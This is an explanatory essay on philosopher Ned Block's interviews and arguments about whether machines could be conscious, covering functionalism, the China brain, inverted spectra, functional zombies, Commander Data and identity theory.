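# Ned Block's public interviews on consciousness and machines

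## Who Ned Block is and what he argues against

Ned Block is an American philosopher of mind who has argued for about fifty years that the way a thing is organised does not settle whether it feels anything. He took his doctorate at Harvard under Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, the view Block later attacked. According to Closer To Truth's *Ned Block*, he chaired the philosophy program at MIT before moving in 1996 to New York University, where he is professor of philosophy, psychology and neural science. In a review of *Blockheads!*, a volume of essays on Block's work, Phillips (2022) reports that Block credits Putnam with teaching him to take science seriously and to see "the utility of science fiction examples in philosophy".

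Block has given interviews about consciousness and machines for about twenty years. The table lists the main ones. Block's list of recordings doesn't include running times. The transcript of his talk with the physicist Sean Carroll is undated, but in it Block mentions that Anthropic's chatbot Claude can now leave an unpleasant conversation, a feature introduced in August 2025. Neil Manson's interview for *The Philosophers' Magazine* is mostly about Block's concepts, with little about machines.

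| Interviewer | Where it appeared | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susan Blackmore | *Conversations on Consciousness* | 2005 | Book chapter |
| Neil Manson | *The Philosophers' Magazine* | Undated | Printed questions and answers |
| Robert Lawrence Kuhn | *Closer to Truth* | Undated | Video |
| Robert Lawrence Kuhn | Closer To Truth Chats | 10 July 2024 | Video |
| Robinson Erhardt | Robinson's Podcast | December 2024 | Video, with excerpts |
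| Sean Carroll | Mindscape | Late 2025 or 2026 | Audio, about 70 minutes, with full transcript |

### Functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Adding is similar, since Block told Carroll that a machine can add with relays and switches or with gears and pulleys. The two machines share almost no parts, but both add because adding depends on which steps lead from which inputs to which outputs. Block calls that pattern the role and the physical process that carries it out the realizer.

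In *What is functionalism?* (1996), Block describes an even simpler machine, which keeps track of whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. It has two internal states. If it gets a 1 in the first state, it outputs "odd" and switches to the second; if it gets a 1 in the second, it outputs "even" and switches back. On the functionalist view, there is nothing more to know about what the first state *is*. The view deliberately leaves out how the state is physically realized, which may be as a position of cogs in one copy of the device and as an electronic state in another.

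Functionalists think pain is like that. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), illustrates the method with a deliberately crude theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replace the mental words with variables and the theory becomes a definition:

*x* is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and *x* is in F₁.

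No mental word remains on the right-hand side. As Block points out, it would be easy to build a gadget with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" that satisfied this definition and felt no pain. The functionalist's answer is that the theory was too thin. For some much richer theory of the mind, being in the state so defined just is being in pain. And if that is right, the consequence for machines is immediate. Nothing in the definition mentions neurons, so a machine whose states stood in the right relations would be in pain in exactly the sense in which we are. (Computational functionalism is the version that makes the right computations necessary and sufficient for consciousness.)

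Functionalism is appealing because it allows that creatures without human brains could be in pain. If pain were identical to a human brain state, they could not be, and that looks like prejudice. Block calls this fault chauvinism. He thinks functionalism has the opposite fault, liberalism, which means attributing minds to things that have none.

### Experience and access

Block argues against functionalism about phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing red or feeling pain. He accepts functionalism about some other aspects of the mind. In the introduction to *Blockheads!*, Pautz and Stoljar describe him as a computationalist about intelligence and a functionalist about how beliefs and desires represent the world.

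When Carroll asked him what consciousness is, Block said that "no one can define it" and that one can only point to it. He did so with thought experiments, including the story of Mary, who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns what it is like to see blue only when she gets out. He had already written in *Some Concepts of Consciousness* that he had no non-circular definition and was not embarrassed by this, since philosophers have seldom managed to define anything in simpler terms. Pointing may fail, however, with someone who doubts there is anything to point to. Block told Carroll that one reviewer of his 1990s paper on the subject could make sense of everything except the phenomenal part, while another had the opposite trouble.

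The first reviewer did understand access consciousness, the availability of information in a mind for reasoning, deciding, acting and reporting. Experience and access usually occur together. A tomato looks a certain way to you, and you can also say that it is red, reach for it or bet on its colour. Block's examples of one occurring without the other are suggestive but not decisive. He reminded Manson that when a refrigerator switches off, you feel you had been hearing the hum for some time without noticing. This may be experience without access, but he conceded that the change in the sound might itself produce that impression. As a possible case of access without experience, he cited a patient who had lost most of the first visual area of the cortex. The patient could read words projected to the surviving part, but reported no visual sensation, only that "it clicks".

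Block distinguishes both access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness, or experience, from self-awareness, which he thinks infants and animals can lack while being conscious. For machines, the important distinction is between access and experience. Access consciousness is defined by function, so a machine with the right organisation would have it. Whether the machine would also have experience is disputed, and Block told Carroll that machines with access consciousness but no phenomenal consciousness are a real possibility.

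### A mind made of people

In 1978 Block applied the functionalist idea that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of to an extreme case. He asked readers to imagine a body that looks like yours from outside but has a crew of little men inside its hollow head. The sensory nerves light up bulbs, a row of buttons drives the motor nerves, and a card on the wall shows which state the system is in. Each man has a single job, such as pressing button 191 and changing the card to M when the card reads G and light 17 comes on. Together the men carry out a table of your organisation, which lists the output and the next state for every combination of state and input.

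Block then replaces the little men with the population of China. In the passage that Pautz and Stoljar quote, a billion people carry two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body, satellites display letters that everyone can see, and the whole arrangement runs for an hour. The argument goes like this:

1. If functionalism is true, anything with your functional organisation has experiences like yours.
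2. The billion people and their artificial body could have your functional organisation for an hour.
3. So if functionalism is true, that system would see red and feel pain for an hour, as you do.
4. There is at least a prima facie doubt that it would feel anything at all.
5. Unless somebody gives us a reason to disregard that doubt, we are justified in rejecting functionalism.

If the doubt is correct, the system is a functional zombie, a being organised as we are but physically different, and without experience.

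Step 4 is an intuition, and Block never claimed it was more than that. Phillips notes that Block called the case "not an overwhelmingly powerful argument" and cautioned that such intuitions are fallible and tend to fade in the face of a well-supported theory. Block's own verdict has also wavered. Pautz and Stoljar observe that in his replies to the *Blockheads!* essays, he tells one critic that the system has no experience because it lacks the biological mechanisms, and tells another that we have no conception of how to find out that it lacks experience.

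Functionalists usually accept step 3 and reject the doubt. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, trace the doubt to size. An intelligent microbe travelling through your brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might conclude that there could be no intelligence there. It would be wrong, and we may be making the same mistake about China. Paul and Patricia Churchland challenged the doubt by calculating that a system complex enough to match a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people, as Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*. Nobody can picture that many people, so it is hard to see why our intuitions about them should count for much.

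The microbe example is a good answer to someone who thinks the system has no intelligence, but Block grants it intelligence, beliefs and desires, and withholds only experience. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson restrict their reply to belief, desire and intelligence, and leave feeling for another chapter. One could extend the diagnosis to feeling, since size might mislead us there too. That would weaken step 4 but give no positive reason to think the experience is present.

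William Lycan tried a different repair. He added human physiology and biological purpose to the definition so that the billion people would no longer satisfy it. In *Qualia* (1995), Block answers that a definition that includes our physiology would exclude other creatures that have minds. It would also abandon the idea that different hardware can realise the same mind, leaving "functionalism in name only".

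### The inverted spectrum

Block's other main argument, which he published with the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1972, is about a functional copy that feels something different, rather than one that may feel nothing, as in the China case. The idea goes back to John Locke. Suppose ripe tomatoes look to Jill the way grass looks to Jack, and grass looks to her the way tomatoes look to him, while blue and yellow things look the same to both. Jill learned to call tomatoes "red" like everybody else, because the word is tied to the tomatoes, not to her experience of them. She sorts objects by colour as Jack does, and her inner states have the same causes and effects as his. If two such people are possible, then people with the same functional organisation can have different experiences, so experience must be something more than functional organisation.

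Block and Fodor argued that the story of inverted colour experience is coherent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that a coherent story can still describe something impossible. Human colour vision is also asymmetrical. We can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so tests might detect a real inversion. Block replies that this detail of human vision hardly matters, because if there could be creatures much like us whose colour experience lacked the asymmetry, functionalism would be false of them, and therefore false as a general theory.

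Block gave Carroll a possible real case, which would be more convincing than a coherent story. The case was pseudonormal colour vision, which he credited to the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin. The retina has three kinds of cone, tuned to short, medium and long wavelengths. Telling red from green depends mostly on the medium and long cones. The medium cones normally contain the pigment chlorolabe, and the long cones contain erythrolabe. One genetic defect puts chlorolabe in both kinds, and another puts erythrolabe in both. Either defect alone makes a person red-green colour-blind. Somebody with both defects has the pigments swapped, with erythrolabe in the medium cones and chlorolabe in the long cones.

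On the standard theory, as Ross (1999) explains in *Color Science and Spectrum Inversion*, a later stage of the visual system compares the outputs of the long and medium cones. It signals red when the long cones respond more strongly and green when the medium cones do. With the pigments swapped, a tomato should set off the signal that grass sets off in other people. Nida-Rümelin (1996), in *Pseudonormal vision*, cites an estimate that about 14 in 10,000 men have swapped pigments. They would not know it, and Block said that they would act pretty much like anybody else.

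Block also told Carroll that there definitely are people with swapped pigments, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. The estimate is a prediction from genetics, not a count of cases, and Ross wrote in 1999 that nobody knew whether anyone had the condition. Block was more careful about whether swapped pigments would lead to swapped experience. That depends on assumptions about how the pigments connect to the later comparison stage, which he said "we have no way of testing." One of these is presumably that a cone's wiring depends on the kind of cone it is, whatever pigment it contains. If the wiring depended on the pigment instead, swapping the pigments would not swap the experience.

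A functionalist can accept the claim about wiring and still resist the conclusion. On the version Ross defends, an experience is an experience of red partly because of its relation to red things in the world. Most people and pseudonormal people therefore both see red, even though opposite signals carry it. Nida-Rümelin had anticipated this reply, arguing that the brain has no information about which light caused the signal, so it would be a mystery how the same signal could give one person a red sensation and another a green one. Ross answers that this assumes experience depends only on the state of the brain, which his kind of functionalist denies. He seems right that colour science alone does not establish that assumption.

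Block had already conceded much to a related functionalist reply. Suppose red things cause one pattern of activity in a visual area of my brain and a different pattern in the same area of yours. The functionalist says we should compare whole brain states rather than local patterns. Both our brain states lead us to call a tomato "red" and to group it with blood and fire hydrants, so the functionalist counts them as two realizations of a single experience. Block admits that at this stage the defender of inversion is "stymied".

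Block gets round this by comparing one person at different times. You start with normal vision. Surgeons then fit colour-inverting devices in your retinas, and red things look the way green things used to. After some years you call tomatoes "red" again without thinking, though you remember how they once looked. Then amnesia wipes out that memory. You now function as you did at the start, yet what you said before the amnesia suggests that your colours are reversed. Block thinks the adaptation period is the weak point, because a functionalist can doubt whether things would keep looking the same to you while all your responses to them changed.

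Block rejects functionalism but accepts physicalism, the view that everything, consciousness included, is physical. Exact physical duplicates with inverted colours are just as easy to imagine as functional ones, and so is a physical zombie, a duplicate with no experience at all. Block rules these out because he is a physicalist. He told Manson that an older option is still open, on which phenomenal properties are simply neurological properties. His case against functionalism also depends on his physicalism. He says that the most powerful arguments on his side presuppose that experience depends on the brain, a premise Ross does not grant.

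## The conversation with Susan Blackmore, 2005

In *Conversations on Consciousness*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2005) interviewed twenty-one philosophers and scientists, including Francis Crick, Roger Penrose, David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett. She asked each why consciousness is such a difficult subject and asked several whether there could be zombies. Oxford University Press's American press release for the book (2006) lists the chapter headings. Chalmers's is "I'm conscious: he's just a zombie" and Block's is "I'm trying to refute functionalism".

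The blogger Dan Jones (2006), in *The Zombic Hunch and the Limits of Thought Experiments*, quotes Block's answer about zombies. He quotes nothing Block said about why consciousness is hard to explain, and he reports only one example about robots. But Block (2002) had written about both subjects shortly before, in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*.

Block begins that paper with T. H. Huxley's complaint that consciousness arising from nervous tissue is as unaccountable as the genie appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. If neuroscientists found that a certain oscillation between the cortex and the thalamus goes with seeing orange, we still wouldn't see why it goes with that experience rather than another, or none. Philosophers call this the explanatory gap. A physicalist can reply that the experience *is* the oscillation, as water is H₂O, and that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is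 itself. Block partly agrees, since a true identity has no explanation. But we understand how water could be H₂O, and we have no idea how one thing could be both a feeling and an oscillation. He compares us to people before Einstein, who had no way to understand how mass and energy could be the same thing. Block therefore thinks the gap is in our understanding and gives us no good reason to think that experience is non-physical.

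### The zombie Block believed in

Block told Blackmore that "zombie" has two meanings. A functional zombie is organised as we are but is "physically so different that this person doesn't have the physical basis of phenomenology". According to Jones, Block's example was a person made of silicon chips. A physical zombie is "physically exactly like us, down to every molecule of the brain", but has no experience. Block said, "That zombie I don't believe in, but the functional zombie I do believe in."

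Block's reason was that "the physiology of the human brain determines our phenomenology". If so, a creature with exactly our physiology must have our experience, and physical zombies are impossible. A physicalist can still accept functional zombies, because physicalism requires only that every difference in experience come with some physical difference, which need not affect how the creature functions. A functional zombie meets this requirement because its physiology differs from ours.

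Block's functional zombie feels nothing by definition, because it lacks the physical basis of experience. A functionalist will deny that such a creature could exist. The functionalist holds that the organisation is the whole basis of experience, so nothing can have the organisation while lacking the basis. Block therefore needs some reason to think that the basis is something else, such as biology.

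Being able to imagine a functional zombie isn't enough to show that one is possible, because we can imagine a physical zombie too. Pautz and Stoljar ask why Block doesn't then conclude that experience is separate from everything physical. They find his answer in a paper where he and Robert Stalnaker argue that gaps in our understanding are common even where nobody thinks there is a matching gap in reality. This protects physicalism but somewhat weakens Block's older arguments, because if we can't infer that physical zombies are possible from our ability to imagine them, we can't infer it for functional zombies either.

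Block's other reason is empirical. Pautz and Stoljar report that in 2009 Block quoted a passage in which Dennett lists details that neuroscientists had hoped to ignore but could not, including the geometry of the brain's connections, the location of its neuromodulators and the timing of its spikes. Block took the list as a sign that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, although Dennett does not hold a biological theory of consciousness.

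That seems too quick. The details might matter only because of what they do, and a sufficiently fine-grained functionalism could then include them. Phillips also asks why we should stop at biology. We have experiences, and we are both creatures with brains and information-processing systems. He suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the most general theory that fits the data.

### What Chalmers and Dennett told Blackmore

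Chalmers gave Blackmore almost the opposite answer. He thought zombies probably could not exist in our world, and that a computer with really complex intelligent behaviour "would probably be conscious". But he saw no contradiction in a world physically just like ours with no consciousness in it. God could have made one, he said, speaking metaphorically. He took this to suggest that consciousness is a further property of our world, beyond its physical make-up. When Blackmore asked whether he was a functionalist, he said he was "in some very broad sense", because function and consciousness go together. But he denied that function is all there is to consciousness.

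Block thinks a silicon person in our world could lack experience, and Chalmers thinks it probably could not. Chalmers does think a molecule-for-molecule copy of you could lack experience in a world with different laws, which Block denies. Oddly, this makes Chalmers, who rejects physicalism, more willing than Block to attribute experience to a machine.

Jones originally wrongly thought that Chalmers rejected physical zombies altogether, and accused Block of misdescribing Chalmers's view. A reader objected, Chalmers wrote to Jones making much the same point, and Jones admitted the mistake.

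Dennett, a leading illusionist (someone who holds that phenomenal consciousness, as usually conceived, only seems to exist), had little patience with zombies of any kind. He coined the term "zombic hunch" for the idea that a being could behave exactly as we do, crying at sad movies and enjoying ice cream, without being conscious. He told Blackmore that many people are sure the hunch is right without knowing why, and that they stay sure when shown that the arguments for it are flawed. He said of himself, "I can feel it, but I just don't have it anymore."

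Dennett's remark applies to functional zombies as much as to physical ones, since both behave as we do. But it mainly explains why people keep believing in zombies. Block could accept that explanation and still point to the neuroscience, though the remark would damage his case if the hunch were his only support.

### Commander Data

Even if functional zombies are possible, we might not be able to recognise one. Block's 2002 paper is about a likely candidate, Lieutenant Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode a court has to decide whether someone may switch Data off and take him apart without knowing how to put him back together.

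Block adapts the character for his purposes. His Data matches us in all the causes and effects of mental states that common sense knows about, such as that pain makes people moan. Beneath that level he need not resemble us at all. We can suppose that his brain is made of etched silicon, and that the parts doing the work of our conscious states have nothing in common with our brain mechanisms except what we also share with toasters, such as having molecules. Nor is he secretly run by a crew of little people, like the hollow-headed body in Block's 1978 paper. Block then argues as follows:

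1. We have no reason to think that such an android is impossible.
2. Data's similarity to us is a reason to think he is conscious, but other discoveries could cancel it.
3. The fact that he is made of something fundamentally different is not, by itself, a ground for believing that he isn't conscious.
4. We have no conception of what would be a ground for believing either that he is conscious or that he isn't.

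Block uses "ground" to mean something stronger than a reason and weaker than certainty, but sufficient for knowledge. To illustrate step 2, he imagines an android whose version of pain runs on the process that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, which we don't feel. This would weaken the case, based on the android's behaviour, that it feels pain, but would not prove that it feels nothing.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, and Block admits that he has nothing he is happy to call an argument for that step. He points instead to a difficulty about method. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar brains. Suppose scientists learn that our consciousness depends on certain oscillations, and Data's brain doesn't have them. Unless they already knew whether Data was conscious, they could not tell whether consciousness requires these oscillations or whether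 they are only the way that brains like ours produce it.

The same goes for the laws of sensation. In all the human senses, how strong a stimulus feels is related to how strong it is by a power law:

felt intensity = (stimulus intensity)ⁿ

The exponent *n* differs from one sense to another. The law holds for the brightness of lights and even for how full your mouth feels when someone puts wads of paper in it. If Data's responses did not follow the law, that might mean he had no sensations, or that the law is a fact about human hardware.

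Block can believe in functional zombies and still hold that our experiences help to cause our behaviour. One objection is that like effects have like causes, so if Data behaves as we do, he must have experiences too, or else experience makes no difference to anything. Block has a good reply, which compares two computers that carry out the same computation, one with electricity and the other with fluid. The fluid helps to produce the hydraulic computer's behaviour, but we can't infer that there is fluid in the electrical one. In the same way, experience could help to cause our behaviour while something else plays that role in Data.

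The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that Block should go further and conclude that Data is not conscious. Babies and paralysed patients with Alzheimer's function very differently from us, he argued, but they share our physical make-up, so we are confident that they have experiences. We would have little reason to think that a robot baby felt anything, even if it functioned just like a real one. He concluded that make-up counts for more than function, and that Data has the wrong make-up.

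Block agrees that make-up is a large part of our reason for believing in other minds, but denies that it is the whole reason. He also points out that Data may share a physical basis with us after all, in one of two unusual ways. Consciousness might be the property of having *either* our electrochemical machinery *or* Data's electronic machinery. Or it might be the common-sense organisation we share with Data.

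Block doesn't think we could have good grounds for believing either of these. Scientists accept that one thing is identical to another when the identity explains something, and they usually prefer two explanations when two processes are very different. For example, water freezes by forming a lattice, but molten glass hardens without forming one, and scientists don't regard that as freezing. Still, having no way to establish a hypothesis is not evidence that it is false. Block imagines Data making a similar point at his trial: "I similarly lack a conception of how to find out whether you are conscious."

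Block calls this the harder problem. Physicalists who believe in experience expect creatures that share an experience to share some physical property that explains it. Data seems to have no such property, so they would naturally assume that he isn't conscious, but they must also admit that the question is open. Block said that this threatened his own view that consciousness is "a matter of the biology of the organism, not (just) its information processing".

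Pautz and Stoljar press Block on this. If the biological theory is probably right, then Data is probably not conscious, but Block won't draw that conclusion. His distinction between a reason and a ground helps a little, because he can say that silicon is some reason to doubt Data's consciousness without being a ground for denying it. The paper is harder to reconcile with what he told Blackmore. According to Jones, he concluded that the person made of silicon chips *would* lack the physical basis of experience. Unless Block was only stipulating this to explain what he meant by a functional zombie, he was more confident in conversation than in print.

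### Replacing neurons with chips

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, had already argued that a silicon person like the one Block described would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience.) His fading qualia argument can be set out like this:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you, with your organisation down to the level of single neurons, has no experience.
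2. Surgeons could turn you into such a copy by replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly what the neurons did.
3. You have experience at the start and none at the end, so at some point your experience either vanishes all at once or begins to fade.
4. If it vanishes all at once, a single chip makes the difference between full experience and none, which is very hard to believe.
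5. If it fades, there is a stage at which red things look washed out to you, but you sincerely report that they look as vivid as ever, because the chips preserve everything you say and everything that leads you to say it. You are thinking clearly and are badly wrong about your own experience, which is also very hard to believe.
6. So the silicon copy probably has experience.

Steps 4 and 5 describe things that are implausible rather than contradictory, so the conclusion is only about what could happen in our world. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers still allows for zombies in worlds with other laws of nature.

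We can learn much less from the argument about Commander Data. The surgeons preserve your organisation in fine detail, whereas Data matches you only in the ways people know about through common sense. There may be no series of small replacements that would turn you into him while keeping your functioning intact throughout. So even if Chalmers is right about the chips, Block can leave open whether Data is conscious.

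Block replied in 2019 to the version of the argument that the philosopher Michael Tye gave in *Blockheads!*, and discussed it that August on the podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, in *Ep. 223* (2019). Tye thinks that you would still be conscious after surgeons replaced all your neurons with chips. He thinks the same of another of Block's science-fiction cases, in which tiny aliens build spacecraft that behave like our elementary particles, and your body gradually comes to be made of these spacecraft. But he denies that a billion people with radios would together be conscious, and concludes that a thing's history affects whether it has experience.

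Phillips quotes Block's complaint that Tye appeals to "plausibility" at every crucial point. Block counted ten variants of the word. The complaint also applies to Chalmers, who rejects both sudden and gradual loss of experience because he finds them implausible. Block also had some evidence against step 5. After certain brain injuries, people who are paralysed on one side sincerely deny that anything is wrong, a condition called anosognosia for hemiplegia. Block called studies of it a "useful corrective" to the idea that experience and our beliefs about it can't differ much.

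These patients show that people can be badly wrong about themselves. But their mistake is about whether they are paralysed, and it takes a further argument to show that they are wrong about what they feel. They also have brain damage, while the person in step 5 reasons as well as ever. Chalmers could accept that an injury can separate belief from experience and still doubt that a series of perfect replacements could.

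Block's other views suggest a stronger reply, though this is an inference. In his response to Tye, as Pautz and Stoljar report, he said that something about our biology, perhaps its "electrochemical character", is probably essential to any experience. He is also a functionalist about belief. If he is right on both counts, the chips would remove the biology that experience needs but keep the functional organization that belief needs. You would go on believing that red things look vivid for the same reason you went on saying so. Step 5 would then describe what we should expect, and dismissing it as implausible would assume that Block's theory is false.

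In 2002, Block suggested that we think about our experiences partly by using experiences or mental images, which complicates the reply. If so, some of your thoughts about red might fade along with the red. Even without that suggestion, the reply implies that halfway through the operation you would be as sure of your vivid experience as you are now, but wrong. On this view, your present belief is correct because your brain is made of the right material, and you can't discover that by introspection.

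## The Closer to Truth interviews

*Closer to Truth* is an American public television series that began in 2000. Its host, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, has a doctorate in brain research and interviews scientists, philosophers and theologians about the universe, the mind and God. He interviewed Block about the mind-body problem, whether a person can be a soul, and whether consciousness is an illusion. *Closer to Truth* also lists an interview with Block for an episode called "What's the Stuff of Mind and Brain?"

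The series' website does not date these four interviews, but other websites help date two of them. Science and Religion Today's *what is mind body problem* (2009) quoted the mind-body interview in January 2009, so Kuhn must have recorded it by then. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies reposted Block's *On Consciousness as an Illusion* (2013) in August 2013. It is probably the video that Block (2012) had posted on the website of Frontiers, an academic publisher, with a filming date of 23 April 2010 and keywords including "Illusion" and "Daniel Dennett".

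### Water and adding

In Closer To Truth's transcript of the mind-body interview, Kuhn first asks what the mind-body problem is, and Block replies that it is the problem of the mind's fundamental nature. He says different aspects of the mind have different kinds of nature. Water has a chemical nature, a certain structure of hydrogen and oxygen. Something is an adding machine because of its function, and we know that just from having the concept. "Consciousness is like water," Block told Kuhn. "It has a biological essence." He says thought and other aspects of cognition are probably mainly functional, like adding. They depend on how mental representations function to produce thinking.

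People drank water for thousands of years before chemists discovered its structure, which now determines whether an unfamiliar liquid is water. If a liquid on another planet filled the lakes and quenched thirst but had a different structure, it would not be water. Putnam, Block's teacher, made this example famous. Adding has no hidden nature of this kind, since an adding machine can be made of anything.

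Kuhn did not ask about robots or computers in this interview, and Block drew no conclusion about them. But his comparison suggests one, which is an inference:

1. Thinking is mainly a matter of how representations function.
2. A machine without our biology could have representations that function in the right way.
3. So such a machine could think.
4. Consciousness has a biological nature, which the machine might lack.
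5. So a machine could think without feeling anything.

This leaves open whether some other machine could feel. If engineers built one with the biological property in question, it would be conscious, just as water made in a laboratory is water.

John Searle, whom Kuhn interviewed for the same episode, would reject the argument's first step. In Closer To Truth's transcript, he repeats his Chinese Room argument. Searle knows no Chinese, but he could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese and give all the right answers without understanding any of them. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually answer that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Block would presumably be open to this, since he grants intelligence and beliefs to the billion people with radios.

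Step 4 is harder to defend. The comparison with water explains Block's view of consciousness but gives no reason to accept it, and a functionalist will say that consciousness, too, is like adding. Chemists could compare liquids from anywhere, but scientists who study consciousness can start only from creatures with brains like ours, as Block had pointed out in discussing Commander Data. Given that difficulty, Block's statement that "It has a biological essence" is surprisingly confident.

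Block gave a little more of his case in *Theories of Consciousness* (2009), lecture slides at MIT that compare the main scientific theories. On the global workspace theory, a conscious state is one that the brain broadcasts widely, so that we can report it, remember it and reason with it. On higher-order theories, it is a state that one is conscious of being in. Block objects, on behalf of the biological theory, that broadcasting and higher-order states are "things consciousness does, not what consciousness is".

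The slides also include the proposal that the experience of seeing motion might be a loop of activity running from MT+, a brain area that responds to motion, back to V1 or V2, where visual signals arrive earlier. This makes the biological theory more specific, but it also raises a difficulty, because engineers can build feedback loops in silicon. To keep the theory biological, Block would have to hold that the loop matters because of the neural tissue it runs through, and functionalists will ask why the pattern of signals isn't enough.

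### How an identity can be true and still puzzle us

Block's view descends from the identity theory, which holds that consciousness is identical to a process in the brain. He told Kuhn that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's proposal of the theory in the late 1950s, following the psychologist U. T. Place, was a key event in the history of the mind-body problem. In a chapter for Gazzaniga's *The Cognitive Neurosciences IV* (2009), Block traces the idea that consciousness is a biological state back to Democritus and Hobbes, and includes Herbert Feigl among its modern founders.

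Smart and Place took their model from science. Scientists had discovered that heat is the motion of molecules and that fire is oxidation. In each case, they had found one thing that people had been describing in two ways, not two things that always occur together. Block said that the "is" in these statements is the same as in "two plus two is four".

Kuhn suggested that if the mind is the brain in this sense, we have a complete answer, "a full stop". Block agreed, but said that we sometimes need a further explanation of how an identity *could* be true. For example, if what it is like to see red is a certain property of the brain, we would still want to know how a mental property could be a brain property.

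Kuhn then asked what had happened to the identity theory, which he said philosophers no longer commonly accept because they could not establish the identity. Block replied that people have trouble understanding how the theory could be true, "even if it is true". He attributed this to the explanatory gap and added that we don't even see how we could close it.

Philosophers also gave up the identity theory because it was charged with chauvinism, an objection Block takes seriously but did not raise with Kuhn. The water view faces the same problem, because it implies that an octopus either shares our biological basis for pain or feels none. Block could say that the basis will turn out to be general enough for octopuses to share, but that would leave open how general it is and whether a machine could share it too.

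Block returned to the comparison with matter and energy to explain why the gap doesn't refute the identity theory. He credited the comparison to his New York University colleague Thomas Nagel. In Nagel's version, someone tells a pre-Socratic Greek philosopher that matter is energy. The philosopher can't understand this because his concepts of matter and energy don't let him see how they could refer to the same thing. Block said that even if someone told us what consciousness is in the brain, we wouldn't really understand it.

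If so, we need better concepts as well as more data. Kuhn doubted this. He suggested to Block that nearly all the work belongs to neuroscience, and that once we understand the brain, we will naturally come to understand experience. Block had "some sympathy" with that, but thought that we first have to separate phenomenal consciousness from other kinds, and that we will probably have to revise our ordinary concepts to match the scientific ones.

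Block seems right about this. If researchers look for the brain basis of consciousness by comparing brain activity when people report seeing a shape with activity when they don't, they might mistake the basis of reporting, which belongs to access consciousness, for the basis of experience. More of the same data would not correct the mistake.

Nagel's comparison shows that an identity can be true even if nobody understands it, but not that this one is true. Someone who thinks that experience is non-physical will say that the Greek was missing some physics, but that we would still be puzzled however much physics we learned.

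Kuhn objected that some philosophers think consciousness is fundamentally different from virtually anything else in science, so the hard problem of explaining experience may be almost impossible to solve. Block answered that we shouldn't "conflate our current lack of understanding with a principled problem". He said that a hundred years ago people could not understand how life could be biological, and now they do. He was optimistic that the same would happen with consciousness.

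The history of biology supports Block less than he suggests. Chalmers and others have pointed out that people were puzzled by how mere matter could do things such as grow, heal and reproduce. Biologists explained life by finding the mechanisms that do these things. In Block's terms, life turned out to be rather like adding. But he holds that explaining everything consciousness does would not tell us what it is, so the success with life is a poor guide to whether we can explain experience. Heat and water are better precedents for him, since scientists discovered what they are made of.

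### Souls

In Closer To Truth's transcript of the interview on souls, Kuhn asked Block about the traditional answer that a mind needs something immaterial. Block called it "the explanation of despair". He said that people try something immaterial when they can't find anything material that makes a person a person, but that the soul is "just a name for something we don't understand".

Kuhn took the opposite side, telling Block, "You're the one providing the depression." Every religious tradition has held that we have an immaterial self, he said, and billions of people believe it today. He said these people find the belief exciting and think that reducing everything to a brain is the real despair.

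Block conceded that the unsolved problem of consciousness can comfort dualists, who believe that the mind is something beyond the physical. But people once wrongly thought that mold grew out of nothing, and that living things could not reproduce so perfectly without a miracle. Both now have physical explanations, which Block said gives us "at least some degree of hope" that consciousness, the one remaining mystery, will have one too. His main claim here, that it would be a mistake to confidently rule out a physical explanation, is more modest than what he told Kuhn about life, and easier to accept.

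Kuhn then asked what a philosopher would want to know next if somebody proved that consciousness needs an immaterial substance. Block imagined a bush that burns without being consumed. He said that if everybody examined it carefully and agreed about what was happening, but nobody could ever explain it, we would eventually have to think that something supernatural was going on. He would then ask whether it obeyed laws, in which case it might be a part of nature we hadn't come across before, or whether it depended on the whim of a higher being. When Kuhn asked how something immaterial could affect something material, Block said that this question might be even more important, but that we would have to know the laws of the immaterial to answer it.

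For now, Block said, we have "absolutely no reason to believe anything immaterial exists". Kuhn objected that most people think they do have reasons, including their own experiences. Block replied with the example of out-of-body experiences, in which people feel they have left their bodies. He said researchers had found what happens in the brain during them, and could apparently produce them quite reliably by stimulating it. Block described the experience as "identical to, or at least subserved by, a brain process".

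A dualist can accept the second half of that phrase. Dualists usually think that the brain and the soul affect each other, as Descartes thought they did in the pineal gland, so they should expect brain stimulation to change what people experience. The finding doesn't rule out souls, but it removes one reason for believing in them, because we no longer need a departing soul to explain why people feel as if they have left their bodies.

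Block ended by saying, "I'm not going to close the door on the need for something supernatural", though he saw no reason to believe in it now. So when he doubts that a machine would be conscious, he thinks it might lack a physical property that we have, not that it would lack a soul.

### Is consciousness an illusion?

Illusionists can avoid souls more quickly, because if phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, there is nothing for a soul to explain. Block thinks physicalists don't need to go that far. In his encyclopedia entry *Consciousness*, he calls his position inflationism. Inflationists deny that we can analyse concepts of experience in other terms, as behaviourists tried to do when they analysed pain as a tendency to behave in certain ways. But most also think that consciousness has effects and that science may discover what it is. Science reduced heat to the motion of molecules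 without anyone concluding that heat was an illusion, and Block expects a similar result for experience.

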